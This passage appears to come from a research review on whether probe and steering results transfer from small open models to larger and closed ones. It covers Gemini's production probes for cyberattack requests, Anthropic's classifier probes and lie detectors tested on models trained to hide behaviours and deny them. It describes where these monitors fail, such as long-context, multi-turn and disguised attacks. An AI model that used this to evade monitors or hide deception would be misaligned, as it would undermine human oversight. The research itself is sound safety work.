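Model size is the least likely cause of most of these failures. The only clear size effect is that probes do badly on models of around 2 billion parameters. The threshold problem on Kimi K3 may be another, but the evidence comes from a single model. Training data best explain the false alarms on a model's own words and the Apollo probe's failure on the prompted secret. Together with the choice of layer, they also best explain the collapse under style shifts. Uncertain labels affect the results on the maths organism and make Kumar's near-perfect scores misleading. DYL's drop on trained lies could come from the fine-tuning, the labels or both.

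An experiment that varied one factor at a time could settle much of this. It would need these parts:

1. Train the same hidden behaviours, with the same recipe, on several sizes of one family, such as Qwen3.5 at 9, 27, 122 and 397 billion parameters. The two largest are mixture-of-experts models, so a dense family would be better if one with enough sizes existed.
2. Make each behaviour depend on one line of the system prompt, as in the cloud-company organism, so that the same denial is a lie in one context and true in the other.
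3. Give the untrained model of each size the same secret in a prompt, as Cooney and colleagues did.
4. Measure how often each organism acts on its belief in indirect tasks, such as translations that depend on the user's sex, and fix this belief score before running any probe.
5. Train one probe design on narrow data and on broad data, with the same number of examples and the layer chosen in advance.

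If broadly trained probes became less accurate as model size increased among organisms with equal belief scores, size would be the cause. A gap in accuracy between narrowly and broadly trained probes at every size would suggest a problem with the probes' training data. If the misses were concentrated in organisms with low belief scores, the labels would be the problem. A gap between trained and prompted secrets at equal belief scores would show that fine-tuning itself makes the lie harder to detect. The hardest part would be keeping belief equal across sizes, since a small model may learn only to repeat a denial while a larger one learns the goal behind it.

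## Whether findings transfer from a small model to a larger one

Researchers who study a small model usually hope that their findings also hold for larger ones, but this can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that the same property can be read from both models, so training a separate probe on each one works. A stronger claim is that the models represent the property along corresponding directions, so a probe or steering vector from the small model still works in the large one after a suitable conversion. The strongest is that both models produce a behaviour through the same mechanism, such as a few attention heads that do the same job in each.

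Wu and Wei's results are good evidence for the weakest claim. But probes trained separately on each model share only their labels, so their success doesn't show that the models represent a property in a similar way.

### Converting a direction with a map

A small model's probe can't run directly on a larger model, because the activations have different widths. Even at equal widths, the fifth number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the fifth number in the other's. Researchers therefore fit a map between the two:

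1. Run both models on the same texts, which need no labels. Save the activations h_small and h_large for the same token, at one layer in each model.
2. Find the matrix M and the constant c that make M·h_large + c as close as possible to h_small on average.
3. Substitute h_small ≈ M·h_large + c into the small model's probe:

w·h_small + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_large + (w·c + b)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the large model.

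Suppose the small model has a width of two and the large one a width of three. Let the rows of M be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and let c = (1, 0). If h_large = (−1, 1, 2), the map gives h_small = (2, −1). With w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the small model's probe gives h_small a score of 1 before the sigmoid. The converted probe has weights (1, 0.5, 0.5) and constant 0.5, so its score for h_large is −1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5, which is also 1.

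In this example, adding any multiple of (−1, 1, 1) to h_large changes neither the map's output nor the converted probe's score, so the map loses any information along that direction. A real large model may have thousands of extra dimensions, and a probe from a small model can't detect anything that the large model represents only in those dimensions.

Steering needs a map in the other direction, h_large ≈ N·h_small + d. If a steering vector v changes h_small to h_small + v, the large model's activation should change by

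(N·(h_small + v) + d) − (N·h_small + d) = N·v,

so the constant d cancels. If the rows of N are (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), then v = (2, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1). Researchers usually rescale the result and choose a new strength for the large model.

A good probe may steer poorly, even within the same model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering with the best probe for truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

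### Two studies within model families

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that a map of this kind links any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens. They steered the 9B model on multiple-choice tasks, once with its own steering vectors and once with vectors mapped from the 2B model, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. On most tasks, the two sets of scores were highly correlated.

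That measure is lenient because both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions. The correlation would be perfect even with no steering. The change from the unsteered score would be more informative. The paper's formula also adds the constant d to each converted vector, which shifts every vector the same way, whatever behaviour it is for. In the example above, if d were (−1, 0, 0), the steering vector would become (0, 2, 1) instead of (1, 2, 1).

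As further evidence, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 SAE feature vectors to the 2B model's. The total error was about 114, far less than for random matrices. But if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for SAEs, the total before fitting is √16,384, or 128. Because each vector in the 9B model has 3,584 numbers, the fit would remove about 22% of the squared total by chance, leaving an error of about 113. An error of 114 is therefore roughly what unrelated features would give, and the random matrices may have had a larger error only because their entries were larger. One likely reason for the poor fit is that the test matched features by position, although separately trained SAEs don't list them in a common order. The comparison therefore doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't count against the steering results either.

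In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between two models' activations in both directions at once, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't return the original. They moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and tested them on eight classification datasets. Without retraining, a linear probe trained on the smaller model's activations was about as accurate on the larger model as one trained there. Probes that used only a few SAE features also did better than chance on most datasets, but did poorly at recognising programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them.

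These models are tiny, and one is only about twice the size of the other. The steering test used Gemma-2-2B and 9B. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a vector that should make the model answer in that language, and tried it on 163 English prompts. These are some of the results for the 9B model:

| Language | Answers in that language, 9B's own vector | Answers in that language, vector from 2B |
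|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% |

Across all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors worked on 32% of prompts and the converted ones on 22%. The converted vectors were therefore about 70% as effective on average, though hardly any individual language was near that figure. The converted vector was nearly as good as the 9B model's own for German, useless for Greek and Czech, and much better for the last four languages in the table. Since the 9B model could clearly be steered into those four, its own vectors for them must have been poor and are a bad baseline.

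Conversion worked better for languages that were more common in web text. The researchers had fitted the map on a mostly English collection of web pages, which gave little information about where the models represent Czech. They suspect a similar problem with the chat versions of the two models, where converted vectors for following formatting instructions were generally weak. The text used to fit the map contained none of the chat format's special tokens. Anyone converting a direction should therefore fit the map on text that contains the property the direction represents.

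The maps also lose more going up in size than going down. When the 2B model did the first part of the computation and the 9B model finished it, the prediction loss was 3.28 (lower is better), worse than the 2B model alone (2.52) or the 9B model alone (2.36). With the order reversed, the loss was 2.73. A probe moved to a larger model relies on the downward map, while a steering vector relies on the upward one, which may be one reason probes tend to transfer better.

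Starting from a converted SAE can also reduce the computation needed for training, by 30 to 50% on Pythia-160M. Without further training, an SAE moved from Gemma-2-2B to 9B was a poor replacement for a native SAE, because it left 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 21% on the original model.

### Larger gaps and other families

Bello and colleagues left open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a gap of that order in one family, moving a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters in total, 22 billion of them active. The direction makes a reasoning model check its own work less often. Vitenko measured how many tokens this saved on 400 mathematics questions, and how it affected accuracy on 128 harder competition problems:

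| Model | Tokens saved | Tokens saved, random direction through the same map | Accuracy change on hard problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | – | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −6.6% | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 30.2% | −7.2% | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 35.1% | −3.5% (on development questions) | −5.6 |

Random directions made the answers longer, so the savings come from the particular direction, not from the map or from disturbing the model. This is good evidence that a steering direction can still work in a much larger model. The similar savings at every size are less impressive, because Vitenko chose each larger model's steering strength to bring its savings on development questions close to the 1.7B model's, within a limit on lost accuracy.

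Reading the larger models through the small one was less successful. Vitenko had trained a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks that describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description, on the 1.7B model. Through a map, it could also describe activations from the 8B and 30B models. Vitenko then examined places where the small and large models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work. The descriptions reflected this difference only faintly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. They mostly described the shared text and included very little that was specific to the larger model. A converted probe could have the same weakness.

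*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering directions related to safe tool use transferred from smaller models to larger ones, including from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested transfer between families, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers used maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. The converted probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. The converted steering vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and kept a smaller share than the probes did in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

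The probe results look less good as error rates. If the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a probe that keeps 81 to 91% of the part above 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. Its error (1 − AUROC) is then 0.07 to 0.12 instead of 0.03, or roughly two to four times as high. Still, the three families differ in tokenizer and training data, so a useful map doesn't strictly require either to be shared. All three models are mid-sized, so the test doesn't cover a change of family combined with a large change in size.

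### The hypothesis that models converge

If all good models learned the same representation, we would expect findings to transfer between them. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes something close to this. It argues that models' representations become more alike as the models grow more capable, even when they differ in architecture or when one processes images and another text. The representations would converge on a statistical model of the world that produced the data.

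The evidence came from pairs of images and captions. Vision models processed the images, language models processed the captions, and the resulting activations were compared. A local measure finds the ten captions nearest to each caption in the language model's activation space, then checks how many of their images are among the ten nearest to the original caption's image in the vision model's activation space. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the items at once. Scores on both types of measure were higher for more capable language models.

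The strongest recent criticism of these scores is that larger models can get higher ones by chance (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). Larger models are wider, and with a fixed number of texts, the CKA between unrelated activations rises with width. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and larger models have more layers, so they have more pairs to choose from.

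To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and replace the real score s with

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or with zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.35, for example, the corrected score is only 0.08.

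They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. Chance alone gives an overlap of only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, on that measure, regardless of width. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

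Other researchers still disagree about what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for relations rather than distances. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which would preserve distances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. It also warns that a good match can be almost guaranteed if any linear map is allowed and there are few texts. The remedy is to test on new texts, as with probes that have more weights than labels.

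This debate has limited bearing on transferred probes. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can fit well even if distances differ between the two models. And even when points have similar near neighbours in both models, one linear map may not work across the whole space. Gröger and colleagues also compared older language models with vision models, which is a much harder case than comparing two sizes of Qwen. Tests that transfer a direction from one model to the other and measure how well it works are more useful for choosing a model than any general similarity score.

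### Whether the mechanism is the same

Two models can represent a property along corresponding directions and still use it differently. Chen and colleagues found one example when they moved an SAE feature from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. In the small model, the feature switched off an attention head. In the larger model, it still switched off a head but also seemed to activate another.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether a whole mechanism transfers. It repeats a 2024 study by Ortu and co-authors, who gave GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", which it recalls from training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. Ortu and co-authors concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which answer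 the model gives.

Dotsinski and colleagues first had to fix the data. The original study was meant to include only facts that the model knew, but GPT-2 small gave the correct answer as its top choice for only 5,179 of the study's 10,000 prompts. With new sets of prompts, most of the findings held on both models. Attention contributed more to the outcome than the MLPs did, and a few specialised heads dominated. The heads that favoured the true answer worked mainly by suppressing the copied false answer. In GPT-2 small, making two of these heads attend five times as strongly to the false answer raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. One claim didn't hold on Pythia, which didn't appear to store the fact at the position of the subject ("iPhone").

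On Llama 3.1 8B, recall and copying still competed, but the team found no small set of heads that controlled the result. Switching off the main copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The early layers seemed to contribute almost nothing, while about half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer.

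Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, so the difference between them doesn't show that the mechanism disappears as models grow. The difference is more likely to come from the newer model's training or architecture, or from the method. The team looked for important heads with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier activations to see which word those activations make most likely. They note that the logit lens may be unreliable on some models, so Llama may have the specialised heads even though the team didn't find them.

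Even in GPT-2 small, the original finding was narrower than it looked, since strengthening the same two heads made true answers more common than copied ones for only three topics, including cars and computers. Many prompts on these topics contain the answer, because a product name like "Honda Aviator" includes the company's name. A researcher should therefore check that a mechanism holds across several topics in the small model before looking for it in a larger one.

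### Access to the larger model

Using a map to study a large model requires access to that model's internals. Fitting the map takes activations from both models on the same texts, and the converted probe needs the large model's activations for every new text. Steering requires adding the vector inside the large model and testing different strengths there. Bonás and colleagues state that their method requires access to the receiving model. Outsiders therefore can't use a map to transfer a probe from an open model to a closed one.

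The map reduces the number of labels needed. But a researcher who has the large model's activations can also train a new probe on them, and Wu and Wei's results suggest that a few hundred labels can produce a fairly good probe on a large model. Training a new probe is therefore usually simpler, and the new probe can use directions that the small model lacks. Conversion makes more sense when the original is hard to produce, like an SAE or Vitenko's autoencoder, or when the large model rarely shows the behaviour that the labels describe.

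### What would establish transfer to a much larger model

Predicting a larger model's probe error from smaller models, as Wu and Wei do, doesn't test whether the models share a direction. A direct test could use Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, which differ in size by a factor of about 50. It could go as follows:

1. Choose the layers and fit the map on unlabelled text that includes the relevant topics and formats. The map has 4,096 × 16,384 numbers, or about 67 million, so the researchers would need a large amount of text or a simpler map. Bonás and colleagues, for instance, reduced the activations to 256 main directions first.
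2. Train truth probes on the 8B model, convert them, and publish the expected AUROC on the 405B model before using any labels there.
3. Compare the converted probes with probes trained directly on the 405B model, and with random directions sent through the same map.
4. Score separately the facts that the 405B model knows and the 8B model doesn't.
5. Convert steering vectors as well, and compare them with the 405B model's own vectors at an equal side effect on unrelated text.

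The fourth step matters most. On facts that both models have learned, a converted probe could succeed just by recovering what the small model would have represented about the text. If it also separated true from false statements that only the 405B model can classify correctly, it would be detecting something the small model lacks. If it failed on those statements while a probe trained directly on the 405B model succeeded, the small model's probe would be least useful where the large model has learned more.

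Even a good result would only establish a shared direction. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would have to identify the components responsible in the 8B model, predict which components of the 405B model do the same job, and then change those components and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The specialised heads found in a model of nearly the same size were not found in Llama 3.1 8B, so it would be sensible to try this on several mid-sized models first.

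## Whether results from open models hold in closed, deployed systems

Most researchers can't probe a closed model, so they have to judge from open models whether a result also holds in Claude or Gemini. A deployed closed model may differ from a typical study model in several ways:

- It may be much larger than 72 billion parameters, where the best evidence on probe error stops. Outsiders often don't know its size at all.
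- It may be a mixture-of-experts model, like most of the largest open-weight models.
- It has gone through post-training, while many probing studies use base models.
- It may accept very long inputs, up to about a million tokens in Gemini's case.
- Its inputs come from real users, and nearly all of them are harmless.
- Its developer keeps updating it.

Researchers can test some of these differences on open models. For the others, the main evidence is the work Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published on probes for their own models.

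### Post-trained models

In an appendix to their work on base models, Wu and Wei probed the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models on the truth task, using the last-token probe and up to 100,000 labels.

Probe error fell with model size at a similar rate in the post-trained models (α = 0.30) and the base models (α = 0.27 at the same number of labels), and it was 13 to 40% lower in the post-trained models at each size. The post-trained models also needed far fewer labels. The label law's constant B was 16 for them and 281 for the base models, so a probe on the post-trained 7B model gets halfway from guessing to its error floor after about 6 labels, compared with about 100 for the base 7B model. The figure of 6 is an extrapolation, because the smallest training set had 32 labels.

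Post-training changed the law's constants but not its shape. The laws fitted on base models overestimated the error in all 56 measurements on post-trained models, by 0.084 on average. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law on the smaller post-trained models instead, it predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in all four tests.

OLMo-3 shows a similar improvement. With a million labels, post-training lowered the error from 0.111 to 0.096 on the 7B model and from 0.072 to 0.062 on the 32B model. Nearly all of this gain was present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

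Results for the newest models tested are less encouraging. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 expected at that size from the trend across the Qwen3.5 base models. But those base models go up to only 9 billion parameters, so the gap may come from extending the trend too far. All these results are for short factual statements, and it is still unclear whether post-training also makes harmful requests easier to detect.

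### Mixture-of-experts models

Wu and Wei also probed five mixture-of-experts base models. Two belong to families with dense models, which allows a comparison:

| Model | Measured error | Predicted from total size | Predicted from active size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

On each family's own trend line, these errors correspond to dense models with about 13 and 15 billion parameters. Both sizes are between the active and total parameter counts, and closer to the total on a logarithmic scale. Two models are too few to establish a rule for converting sizes. Size alone also doesn't determine the error, since two NVIDIA models, each with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion of them active, had errors of 0.058 and 0.070.

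Mixture-of-experts models may also be easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared the neurons inside experts with those in the MLPs of dense models. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of code. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples with and without the concept, and trained a linear probe on those neurons alone. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

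Probes on experts often came close to their best score using one neuron, while probes on dense models usually needed several. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B. The advantage was largest in models that use the smallest share of their experts for each token. Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to label hundreds of whole experts, and found that many have narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

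The comparison is probably biased toward experts. Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best, so a model with 128 experts per layer had 128 times as many chances per layer to score well as a dense one. Models that use a smaller share of their experts also tend to have more of them, which could explain part of the trend. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens that the model had already sent to it. Their probes read neurons inside experts, whereas most safety probes read the residual stream, so cleaner neurons don't guarantee a better monitor.

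### What happened when Gemini's inputs grew long

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of probes on a closed production model. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training texts were short, but some test inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers made these long inputs by adding a request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

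A probe that averages its score over all tokens fails on long, mostly harmless inputs because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose 200 tokens of a harmful request score 9 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average is (1,800 − 800)/1,000 = 1, so the probe flags it. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the request.

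Taking the highest token score solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. All of them first pass each activation through a small neural network. MultiMax has several scoring directions, takes the highest token score for each and adds them up. The rolling attention probe averages over short windows instead:

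score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running over the ten tokens up to t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. A single odd token is less likely to set off this probe, yet a short harmful passage still counts fully however long the text is. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, produced other designs. It tried about 2,500 and arrived at something like MultiMax by itself.

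| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
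| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

Better training data can also fix the problem. When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long texts, its miss rate fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The rolling design got most of that improvement when trained only on short texts. No design did well on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and only 41 of the 3,175 training texts in the paper's breakdown were of that kind.

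The percentages for long attacks suggest a test set of only about 231 texts, which would mean the rolling probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14. The training set-up may have put the linear probe at a disadvantage. On an open model, the same set-up gave linear probes much lower scores than ordinary logistic regression, which the researchers attributed to settings tuned for larger probes.

The overall error is a weighted average in which, according to the paper, a false alarm on an ordinary request has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. The published totals match the individual rates only if a missed attack also has a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the rolling probe's about 4.2%. Flash has the lower error with either weight, although according to the paper's text, one of the probes beat every language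 model.

### Real users and what Google deployed

The rolling attention probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. These were real coding requests from a different Google product than the one that supplied the training traffic, so the test includes a realistic change of users. Outside researchers have no comparable data on Gemini's users. The long harmless texts were only partly realistic, because Kramár and colleagues made them by artificially lengthening real requests.

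To reduce false alarms, the paper uses a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. A language model judges only the requests in between. When the probe passed 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The paper also reports a cascade that beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

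Kramár and colleagues write that these findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Those probes may differ from the ones in the table, and the error rates come from test sets, not live use. The study covers only users' inputs, not the model's answers. Every classifier missed some deliberately disguised requests, so none can be the only safeguard.

### The probe design from Anthropic

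Anthropic published its own design in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It is the all-layer probe that Wu and Wei later rebuilt on 20 open models. Where Google's probes read one layer, this one joins the activations from every layer into a single long list for each token:

sₜ = w·(hₜ¹, hₜ², …, hₜᴸ) + b

where hₜˡ is the activation for token t at layer l, and L is the number of layers. Its final score is the highest smoothed sₜ, so Google and Anthropic both ended up with the highest local average, which suggests that the idea isn't peculiar to one company's model.

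The probe adds almost no computation to running the model. On Qwen2.5-72B, it has 655,360 weights and needs about 1.3 million operations per token, while the model needs about 145 billion. An earlier Anthropic system from 2025 also passed uncertain cases to a language model. According to Kramár and colleagues, the system kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

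The rebuilt probe's accuracy depends heavily on the task. On Qwen2.5-72B, its error fell to 0.05 with about 790 labels for harmful requests, 2,200 for sycophancy and 83,000 for prompt injection. On the truth, policy-violation and jailbreak tasks, its error stayed above 0.05 even with a million labels. These results are for an open base model, so they don't show how often the probe makes mistakes on Claude.

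Google tested a simpler, related design that reads one layer and smooths an ordinary linear probe's scores only after training. It flagged 13.6% of the long harmless texts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Two probes that both take a smoothed maximum can behave very differently, so copying a design from its short description is risky.

### The weak result on Claude 3.5 Haiku

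The clearest case of a probe failing to carry over to a closed model involves lie detection. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested methods from both groups in several settings where models make statements they are supposed to believe are false. Cooney and colleagues report that probes in the style of Apollo Research's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the original probe had seemed to work well on an open model. There are at least four possible explanations for this difference.

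Results from open models may not hold in closed systems if more capable models hide their lies better. The Apollo probe's rising scores across 31 open-weight models are evidence against this, but only for lies the models were prompted to tell.

The kind of lie may also matter. The Apollo probe also did badly on the Qwen models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, so a similar failure doesn't require a closed or unusually capable model.

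The labels may also be wrong. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that testing a detector requires unambiguous examples of both honesty and deception, including the strategic deception that most worries safety researchers. Cooney and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model holds the opposite belief in any context. A model might know the truth in one conversation but not draw on it in another. A probe that found no lie in the second conversation would then be right, even though the statement would be labeled a lie.

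Finally, the cause may be specific to Haiku, such as how Anthropic trained it. A result from one model isn't enough to distinguish this from the other explanations.

The kind of lie and the labels look like better explanations than capability, because researchers have found both problems in open models, while the evidence so far is against the capability explanation. But this judgement is based on other models, so it doesn't show what went wrong in Haiku.

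### Findings repeated across the divide

Researchers have carried several designs from closed models to open ones, or the other way round, but exact repetitions of an experiment are rare.

The rolling average was first used on open models, and McKenzie and colleagues used it in their work on high-stakes conversations. Kramár and colleagues combined it with an attention probe for Gemini, a closed model, but it proved useful there only after they had changed it and trained it on new data.

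Kramár and colleagues also tested their Gemini probe designs on an open model, Gemma-2-9B, using public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics. The attention probe and AlphaEvolve's designs had a median AUROC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression. The more elaborate probes therefore had an advantage on both models, but their ranking differed. On Gemma, the plain attention probe was as good as any other design. Someone who had seen only those results might well have chosen it for Gemini, where it missed 88% of long attacks.

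The difference probably has little to do with Gemini being closed. The public datasets used the same kind of text for training and testing, and contained nothing like a million-token prompt. Tests on an open model with a long enough context window could have revealed the weakness. Researchers can make their results much more applicable to products by using more realistic inputs, even without access to a closed model.

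Anthropic's all-layer probe also worked on five families of open models, but it performed worse than the simpler last-token probe when labels were scarce. A design chosen by a company with abundant training data may therefore be wrong for a researcher with 200 examples.

Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe is also an open version of earlier work. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained probes on follow-up questions to catch models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The open version uses a different question and targets a different behaviour, so its results support the general approach but not the original detection rates.

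Marks and Nanda (2026) provide an open-model counterpart to Anthropic's lie-detection tests. Like FAR.AI's political questions, their tests use false answers that Chinese models give without being trained to by the researchers. The Qwen3 models occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to contain the correct information. But the models and topics differ from those in Anthropic's study, so even close agreement between the two studies wouldn't explain the Haiku result.

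### What carries over and what researchers must redo

Methods and designs carry over best. A developer can reuse a procedure for collecting matched pairs, a way of combining token scores, or the idea of a cascade without knowing another company's weights.

Trends found in open models are less certain to hold in closed ones. Probe error probably keeps falling with size, but no one has published a test of this across several sizes of Claude or Gemini. Outsiders couldn't apply the scaling law to these models without knowing their sizes, and even the developer would have to fit new constants.

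The probe's weights don't carry over between models, so each new model needs its own probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha's results suggest that an updated model may need one too. Even a retrained probe may perform differently on the updated model. On OLMo-3 7B, the retrained probe's error fell from 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training to 0.105 at the end of the second, then rose slightly to 0.111 in the released base model.

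Developers also have to set thresholds and measure error rates again, on inputs like those their product receives. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks on Gemini and 88% of long ones, with the same model, weights and threshold. If error rates can change this much with input length within one model, an error rate measured on Llama or Qwen can't replace a measurement on a deployed system.

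### A joint study that could test this

Anthropic and Google could do much of the testing without releasing any weights. They could train the last-token and all-layer probes on several sizes of their own models, using Wu and Wei's six tasks and the same numbers of labels. They would fit the laws on the smaller models and give an outside evaluator the prediction for the largest model before probing it. The companies could keep the parameter counts secret by publishing only each model's size relative to the smallest, because changing the unit of size doesn't affect α.

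The evaluator would then need each probe's error on the shared test set, its miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate, and its false alarm rate on a sample of real traffic. Retesting each probe after the next model update, first unchanged and then retrained, would show how quickly it goes out of date. METR already has employee-level access at Anthropic and might be able to check the work if its agreement covers activations.

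Claude 3.5 Haiku needs a separate test, which Anthropic could run using the datasets, model organisms and detectors that Cooney and colleagues have released. Anthropic could prompt Haiku to tell the same lies and train the same seven hidden behaviours into it. If the Apollo probe detected the prompted lies but missed the trained ones, Haiku would behave like the open Qwen models, and the earlier result would be weak evidence about closed models in particular. If the probe also missed the prompted lies, even though Haiku could clearly give the right answers, the cause would more likely be something specific to Haiku. Anthropic would also have to publish the transcripts and labels so that others could check whether the statements were lies.
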